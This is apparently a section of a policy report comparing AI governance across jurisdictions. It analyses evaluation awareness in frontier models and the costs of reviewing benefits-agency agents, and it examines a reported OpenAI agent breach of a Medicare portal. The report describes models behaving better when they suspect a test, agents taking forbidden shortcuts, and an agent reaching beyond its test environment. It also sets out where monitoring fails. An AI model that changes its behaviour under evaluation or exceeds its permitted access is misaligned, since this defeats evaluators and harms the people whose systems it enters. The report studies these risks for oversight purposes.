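The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

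Given that figure, evaluators can't assume that a model is unaware of the test. But the figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it behaved any better as a result. It also doesn't include the rate in ordinary work. If the model also raises the question of whether it is being tested in 96 percent of real jobs, the test may be a fair sample of its behavior.

Normally, 3,000 test runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.1 percent, by the rule of three. Suppose, as a worst case, that the model considered the possibility of a test in 96 percent of runs and always behaved well in those runs. Only the other 120 runs would then be evidence about its behaviour when it suspected nothing, and the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases would be 3/120, or 2.5 percent. The evaluator would need 75,000 runs to lower that bound to 0.1 percent.

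There is thin evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported results described there as very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in 7 percent when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice chose a change that had looked especially telling in earlier work, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

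Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a buyer can't correct the test results for the effect.

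Evaluators can still learn a lot from failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated. A clean result deserves more caution. For a benefits agency, the silent run on live applications is probably the best way to address this, because real files contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones.

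### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. In a benefits office, it might fetch payroll records, email an employer, update the file, draft the decision letter and schedule a payment. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that an agent can change an external system before a person reviews the result, and that existing rules often don't directly address who should monitor it or step in.

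Suppose a national benefits agency, much larger than the one in the housing example, has agents that take 10,000 actions a day, 20 on each of 500 applications. The agency has three main options:

- **Approval of every step.** A person approves each action before it happens. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 83 hours a day.
- **Approval at a checkpoint.** The agent works alone until it is ready to issue a decision. If it recommends refusal in 28 percent of cases, and reviewers spend twelve minutes on each refusal and two on each approval, the work takes 28 + 12 = 40 hours.
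- **Monitoring with power to halt.** Software flags 1 percent of actions, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag, while one person watches the whole system for an eight-hour day. That takes about 17 + 8 = 25 hours.

| Arrangement | Reviewer hours a day | Reviewers, at six hours each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 83 | 14 | Reviewers see fragments, not the case |
| Checkpoint | 40 | 7 | Earlier actions have already happened |
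| Monitoring | 25 | 5 | Harm can occur before anyone reacts |

Requiring approval of every step takes the most staff time and may not be the safest option. Each reviewer would approve about 720 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and these are ideal conditions for automation bias. Reviewers can also miss an error when each step looks fine on its own. For example, an agent may open a payroll record and copy a figure from it, both harmless steps, but then treat one month's pay as typical of the year. Allowing two minutes a step would give reviewers time to look beyond the step itself, but it would take 56 people working a total of 333 hours a day.

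A reviewer at a checkpoint can see the whole case but can't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has emailed an employer to ask about an applicant's wages, the employer knows that she has applied for benefits, whatever the reviewer decides.

Monitoring is cheapest, but agents can keep acting while a reviewer responds to an alert. At 10,000 actions per eight-hour day, the agents would take about 21 actions a minute, or around 200 while a reviewer spent ten minutes on one alert. Automatically pausing the affected application would solve most of this problem. False alarms are harder to avoid. If the software flags 100 actions in a day and catches 8 of the 10 harmful ones, 92 of the flags are false, and reviewers may start to dismiss them all.

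The agency could also combine the two, monitoring everything and requiring a person's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a refusal. With the figures above, that would take 28 + 25 = 53 hours a day. This is more than monitoring alone but much less than approving every step, and no applicant would be refused without a full check. These times are assumptions, and an agency should measure its own before deciding how many agents it can supervise.

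### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecoms and promotes the digital economy, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is guidance, carries no penalties, and has four parts.

The organisation first assesses and limits the risks. It considers how much error is acceptable in the task, what data and systems the agent can reach, and whether its actions are reversible, and then gives the agent only the tools and permissions it needs. For example, a housing agent that only has to read payroll records could not edit them.

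To keep people accountable, the framework also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular checks that this approval still works in practice. It also recommends that organisations divide responsibilities clearly between developers, vendors and users.

The remaining parts cover technical controls and the people who use the agents. Organisations should test whether an agent completes whole tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, then release it gradually and monitor it. Users should know what the agent can do and how to report problems, and should get enough training to keep their skills.

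This fits agents better than most of the binding laws do, because it regulates what an agent can access as well as the purpose it was bought for. But it doesn't set a maximum number of approvals per reviewer or an acceptable error rate, so a benefits office could follow its wording and still assign one person 720 approvals a day.

### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government now plans tighter rules for AI.

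A duty to sort uses by risk would probably not have helped. Nobody had chosen the agent for work on health records, so no list of high-stakes uses would have included it, and no Australian agency had deployed it. Mascellino counts OpenAI among the companies that have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The requirement for evidence before deployment didn't prevent the breach either. Most frameworks treat testing as the safe stage, before a system can affect the public, but an agent with tools can affect outsiders during testing. The test therefore needs its own containment and overseer. In this case, oversight evidently didn't stop the agent in time, but it isn't clear whether the monitoring missed the intrusion or somebody reacted too slowly.

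The clearest failure was in accountability. OpenAI ran the agent, so it was clear who was responsible, yet the government didn't learn of the breach for around three months. During that time, officials couldn't check which records the agent had reached, warn anyone affected or decide whether to close the portal. If OpenAI also discovered the breach late, inadequate monitoring caused part of the delay.

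The American frontier laws might not have shortened the delay. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a minor intrusion into a data portal may not qualify, and any report would go to California rather than Canberra. The White House accord says companies should ensure their models don't access systems in unintended ways, but it is voluntary.

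Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a serious data breach, but it can't report a breach it doesn't know about. Under a better rule, a company running an AI agent that enters a system without permission would have to tell the system's owner within a few days of finding out, whatever the agent's purpose. This rule would be difficult to enforce against foreign developers, though less so against those that sell their products in Australia.

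## How far the national frameworks agree

A duty to report intrusions to a system's owner would work best if many countries adopted it and helped one another enforce it, but their agreement on AI is far too limited for that.

Countries can use the same terms, such as "human oversight", without sharing duties or enforcement. They share duties when similar organisations must do much the same things, and enforcement when breaking a rule has similar consequences. Suppose housing offices in Singapore, Washington and Madrid all use the same scoring software and publish promises of human oversight that look identical to applicants. Singapore's published guidance recommends that oversight, M-25-21 requires it of US federal agencies such as the Washington office, and the EU AI Act will make it a legal duty for the Madrid office from December 2027. Only the Madrid office will answer to an outside regulator.

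### The duties in thirteen jurisdictions

The table covers rules written for AI, together with people's rights against automated decisions under data protection law. It leaves out general law on discrimination, product safety and privacy because including it would fill almost every cell. "Government only" means that a rule binds public bodies but not companies. "In part" means that a rule misses many high-stakes uses or covers only part of the duty. The rows for Brazil and Australia show the position in early 2026.

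| Jurisdiction and main instruments | Sort by risk | Name who is accountable | Evidence beforehand | Human oversight | Restrict or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| US federal agencies: M-25-21, in force | Government only | Government only | Government only | Government only | Government only |
| Colorado: SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding | Absent |
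| Canada: federal directive, in force | Government only | Government only | Government only | Government only | Government only, in part |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force, most fines deferred | Binding | Binding | Binding, in part | Binding | Binding |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act and guidance, in force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| China: rules on algorithms, generative AI and personal data, in force | Binding, in part | Binding, in part | Binding, in part | Binding, in part | Binding, in part |
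| UK: regulators' principles, transparency standard and data law | Government only | Government only | Voluntary | Binding, in part | Voluntary |
| Singapore: model frameworks | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| India: governance guidelines of 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Brazil: bill before the lower house | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
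| Vietnam: AI law, in force since March 2026 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Australia: government AI policy and voluntary guidance | Government only | Government only | Government only | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The frameworks largely cover the same duties, but far fewer jurisdictions make them binding on companies. Every jurisdiction except Brazil and Colorado has at least some guidance on all five duties. Four of the thirteen require companies to produce some evidence before deployment, and six require them to provide some human oversight or review.

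Knowing that a country has an AI law can tell a reader little about how it is enforced. Japan's statute has been fully in force since September 2025, but Prabhakar and colleagues explain that it lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, with no fines for companies. The main risk for companies is embarrassment, which may deter a well-known manufacturer more than an obscure software firm.

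China had no general AI law as of mid-August 2026. Its binding rules mostly cover services offered to the public, such as chatbots and recommendation feeds, and include security assessments and labels on synthetic content. A scoring tool used by a housing office would fall mainly under personal data law, which lets people ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by a machine.

The UK asks existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields. Since 2024 it has also required central government to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Publishing these records is voluntary for other public bodies. Local councils run most of Britain's housing benefit, so the agency in this example could legally choose not to publish any.

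Vietnam's law sorts AI by risk and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, though older systems get at least a year to comply. Brazil's Senate passed a similar bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not approved it by early 2026. Canada's bill for private companies lapsed in January 2025, leaving only the directive for federal departments.

### What the comparative studies found

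In August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues proposed a method to make such comparisons more precise. It starts with a cutoff date and a list of every official instrument a jurisdiction has adopted by then. An evaluator scores this collection on 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social effects. Each criterion has several sub-criteria, scored from 1 (a documented search finds nothing) to 5 (a detailed provision covers the matter). Every score needs a cited provision. If the evidence is missing or unreadable, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable", so that a country doesn't lose points because its documents are hard to find.

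The total is a weighted average, S = Σ w<sub>c</sub> w<sub>j</sub> w<sub>k</sub> s, where s is a sub-criterion's score and the three weights are those of its category, its criterion and the sub-criterion itself. Each category counts for 20 percent by default. Human oversight is one of five criteria in its category, so it makes up 4 percent of the total. Scoring 1 instead of 5 on human oversight would lower a country's total by only 0.16 points. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to look at the category results before the total.

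The study compares eight jurisdictions: China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It describes their rules in detail but doesn't publish a full set of scores. In its worked example, the EU and South Korean statutes score 5 for legal force and Singapore's framework scores 2. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that these scores don't measure quality, since voluntary guidance can describe a practice more clearly than a vague statute.

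The study's method covers only what policies say on paper, and whether different evaluators would reach the same scores has not yet been tested. The limit to written policy matters because the EU and South Korea both scored 5, even though on the study's cutoff date, 15 August 2026, the EU's high-risk duties were still more than 15 months away and South Korea was deferring most fines.

*Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU, the US and China on three uses of AI. All three jurisdictions require an outside assessment before a robotic arm guided by a patient's brain signals can be sold. They differ on another of the uses, AI that collects debts through a central bank's digital currency. The EU would probably require documentation and appeals, the US relies on the debtor's right to dispute a debt, and China may require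 the operator to file its algorithm with the state.

Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but the contrast is plausible because regulators had decades of practice with medical devices before AI arrived. They had much less to build on for automated decisions about money or benefits. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI governance remains fragmented despite agreement on principles.

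### How the ideas spread

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which adopted AI principles in 2019. A revision in 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm. The principles are not binding, but the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, so a government that borrows from either ends up with similar wording.

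The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan. Sharma and colleagues see it as a move towards enforceable rules, but it needs five ratifications to take effect. Each country can also choose how to apply it to companies, so a rejected tenant could have quite different protection in two countries that ratify it.

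Organisations pick up more practical habits from technical standards. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and companies in any country can be certified against it. A company can be certified for its management process even if its housing software is inaccurate.

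Colorado's 2024 act would have given both documents legal weight by letting companies rely on them in their defence. Colorado repealed the act before any company could use that defence, which removed this incentive to follow the documents.

Governments also copy each other's laws, most often the EU Act. Vietnam's law and Brazil's bill resemble it. Many observers expected South Korea to follow it too, but Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the country chose to promote industry instead.

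Trade can spread a rule without any government copying it, a process the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. If the housing company has to document its system's accuracy for Spanish buyers, it can give the same documentation to a Brazilian agency at little extra cost. But trade spreads only the provider's duties, so the Brazilian agency would still be free to give its caseworkers no training and only 20 seconds to review each case file.

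Trade can also weaken rules. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) says the EU's amendments this year came amid diplomatic pressure and pressure from technology companies.

### Colorado repeals its law

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed risk management programmes and impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of its "complex compliance regime", and soon set up a working group to revise it.

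In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado, claiming that the act violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department then moved to intervene. The state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and in May legislators voted overwhelmingly to replace the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

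Supporters of the change said the old law was too complicated and expensive, especially since it covered so many ordinary business decisions. EPIC objects that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the organisations most likely to make high-stakes decisions. For example, most health care organisations covered by federal privacy law are exempt, and insurers that follow Colorado's rules on algorithms generally count as compliant.

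The complaint about complexity was partly justified, but legislators could have shortened the impact assessment instead of abolishing it. California still requires a risk assessment from the businesses its rules cover.

### The EU postpones and South Korea suspends fines

The EU delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months. It gives two main reasons in its amending regulation: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. It says these delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Armangau quotes the head of a trade body for testing companies, who said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Until they did, nobody could designate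 the outside assessors. The Council of the EU also presented the changes as a way to make Europe more competitive.

Critics objected to the delay for opposing reasons. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, argues that guidance and properly funded regulators would have solved these problems without a change to the law. The groups add that the Commission proposed the delay without a robust impact assessment of its own. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are largely cosmetic, since the same demands will return in 2027.

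The missing standards are a weak reason for delaying the rules on housing software, since its maker can assess it without those standards. The missing authorities are a stronger reason, because the agency must send the results of its rights assessment to an authority. Even so, the EU could have required companies to test their software on time and postponed only the steps that needed an authority.

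*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, less than seven weeks before the original deadline. That was too late to help anyone plan. A careful company would already have spent money on most of the work, which a company gambling on a delay had saved.

A permanent change that got less attention affects providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk class. A provider must still register an exempted system, but EDRi notes that the public entry no longer has to include its reasons for the exemption or the countries where it sells the system. A tenants' group could learn from the entry that a company had exempted its housing software, but not why.

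South Korea's ministry wanted to support a young industry and give companies time to adjust. Min, writing before the law took effect, quotes official documents that describe the suspension of fines as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry had also declined to use its power to add to the list of high-risk uses. Under its draft decree, a company that merely used an AI system would not have to take separate measures if the developer had met its own obligations. Min calls the result largely an empty shell and expects effective regulation to come from the country's privacy regulator instead.

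That seems a little harsh, because the duties do apply and the ministry can order a company to correct a breach. But the incentive will stay weak after the grace period ends, since the maximum fine is less than a tenth of what a thorough assessment of the housing software might cost.

Colorado's retreat counts more against convergence than those of the EU and South Korea, because Colorado gave up duties it had shared with the EU. The EU and South Korea kept most of their duties and postponed the consequences, which could still take effect on schedule. A second postponement in either place would be much stronger evidence than the first that governments no longer agree.

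### Why review survived and testing did not

Colorado dropped impact assessments but kept human review after an adverse decision, and described the reviewer's job in more detail than before. Cost is probably part of the reason. If the housing agency refuses 2,800 applicants a year and a tenth of them ask for a review, the reviews take 56 hours a year at twelve minutes each. Reviews cost money only when applicants ask for them, whereas an assessment costs money before the software is even used.

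Review is also easier to defend in a legislature than testing. Courts and benefits offices have heard appeals for generations, and a politician can point to a constituent who got her benefit back, whereas people protected by a good test never find out that it protected them.

xAI's lawsuit, which focused on the provisions about algorithmic discrimination, probably mattered as well. A duty to prevent discrimination in advance may lead a company to compare results between groups and change its model, which raises constitutional questions in the US that rereading one applicant's payslips mostly does not.

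India made a similar reversal on a smaller scale. In March 2024 the government issued an advisory telling online platforms to get its permission before releasing under-tested AI models. Within weeks it replaced the advisory with one that called for warnings about unreliable outputs instead.

This exchange is bad for applicants. In the earlier example, review on request left 246 of 300 wrongful refusals in place because most people never asked. Defenders of Colorado's compromise can fairly reply that a modest duty in force is better than an ambitious one a court might block, but the modest duty will rarely reveal a fault that affects many applicants.

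### The federal rules that lasted

US federal agencies kept their testing rules through a change of president. Langevin compared the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum with its replacement, M-25-21, and found that both require impact assessments, testing before deployment, independent review, staff training and human oversight. Agencies no longer have to give the public plain-language notice of high-stakes AI systems, let people opt out of them, or meet specific duties to find and reduce discrimination. They now have to document possible effects on civil rights and offer an appeal.

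The federal government mostly kept the evidence requirements and cut back individual rights, roughly the reverse of what Colorado did. The most likely reason is that M-25-21 binds only agencies. A vendor may have to help with testing, but it risks less than under a law that exposes it to penalties, and the agency has its own interest in knowing whether a product works.

The order outlasted a statute, even though the president's staff could have rewritten it quickly. A rule's survival seems to depend less on its legal form than on who has to pay for it. A rule can remain in force without being followed, though. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies, and agencies' compliance at the April 2026 deadline was also uneven.

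### What nearly everyone leaves out

The frameworks agree most closely on exempting national security. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's law has a similar exclusion, M-25-21 leaves out national security systems, and the Council of Europe's treaty lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. The EU Act would therefore require testing of software that matches people to payroll records if a benefits office used it, but not if an intelligence service did, where a false match might put someone under surveillance.

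Police get narrower exemptions. The EU treats many police AI systems as high-risk, but police register them in a non-public part of the database and can use live face recognition in some cases despite the general ban.

Officials argue that publishing a system's weaknesses would help criminals and hostile states evade it. That is a good reason to keep test results secret but not to skip the tests, because a reviewer with security clearance could examine a system without publishing anything. The case for such a review is stronger for secret surveillance than for housing benefit, because people under secret surveillance can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

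Remedies differ even where the duties look alike. In the EU, a wrongly refused housing applicant will be able to demand an explanation and complain to a regulator. Colorado's law would offer her a human reviewer if it covers the agency that refused her. M-25-21 provides for an appeal where appropriate, but she can't enforce that provision. Brazilian data protection law entitles her to a review of a fully automated decision but doesn't require a person to carry it out. The AI frameworks of Japan and Singapore give her no individual remedy.

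In most of these places, her best chance of getting the money is still the ordinary benefits appeal, which is older than any of the AI rules.
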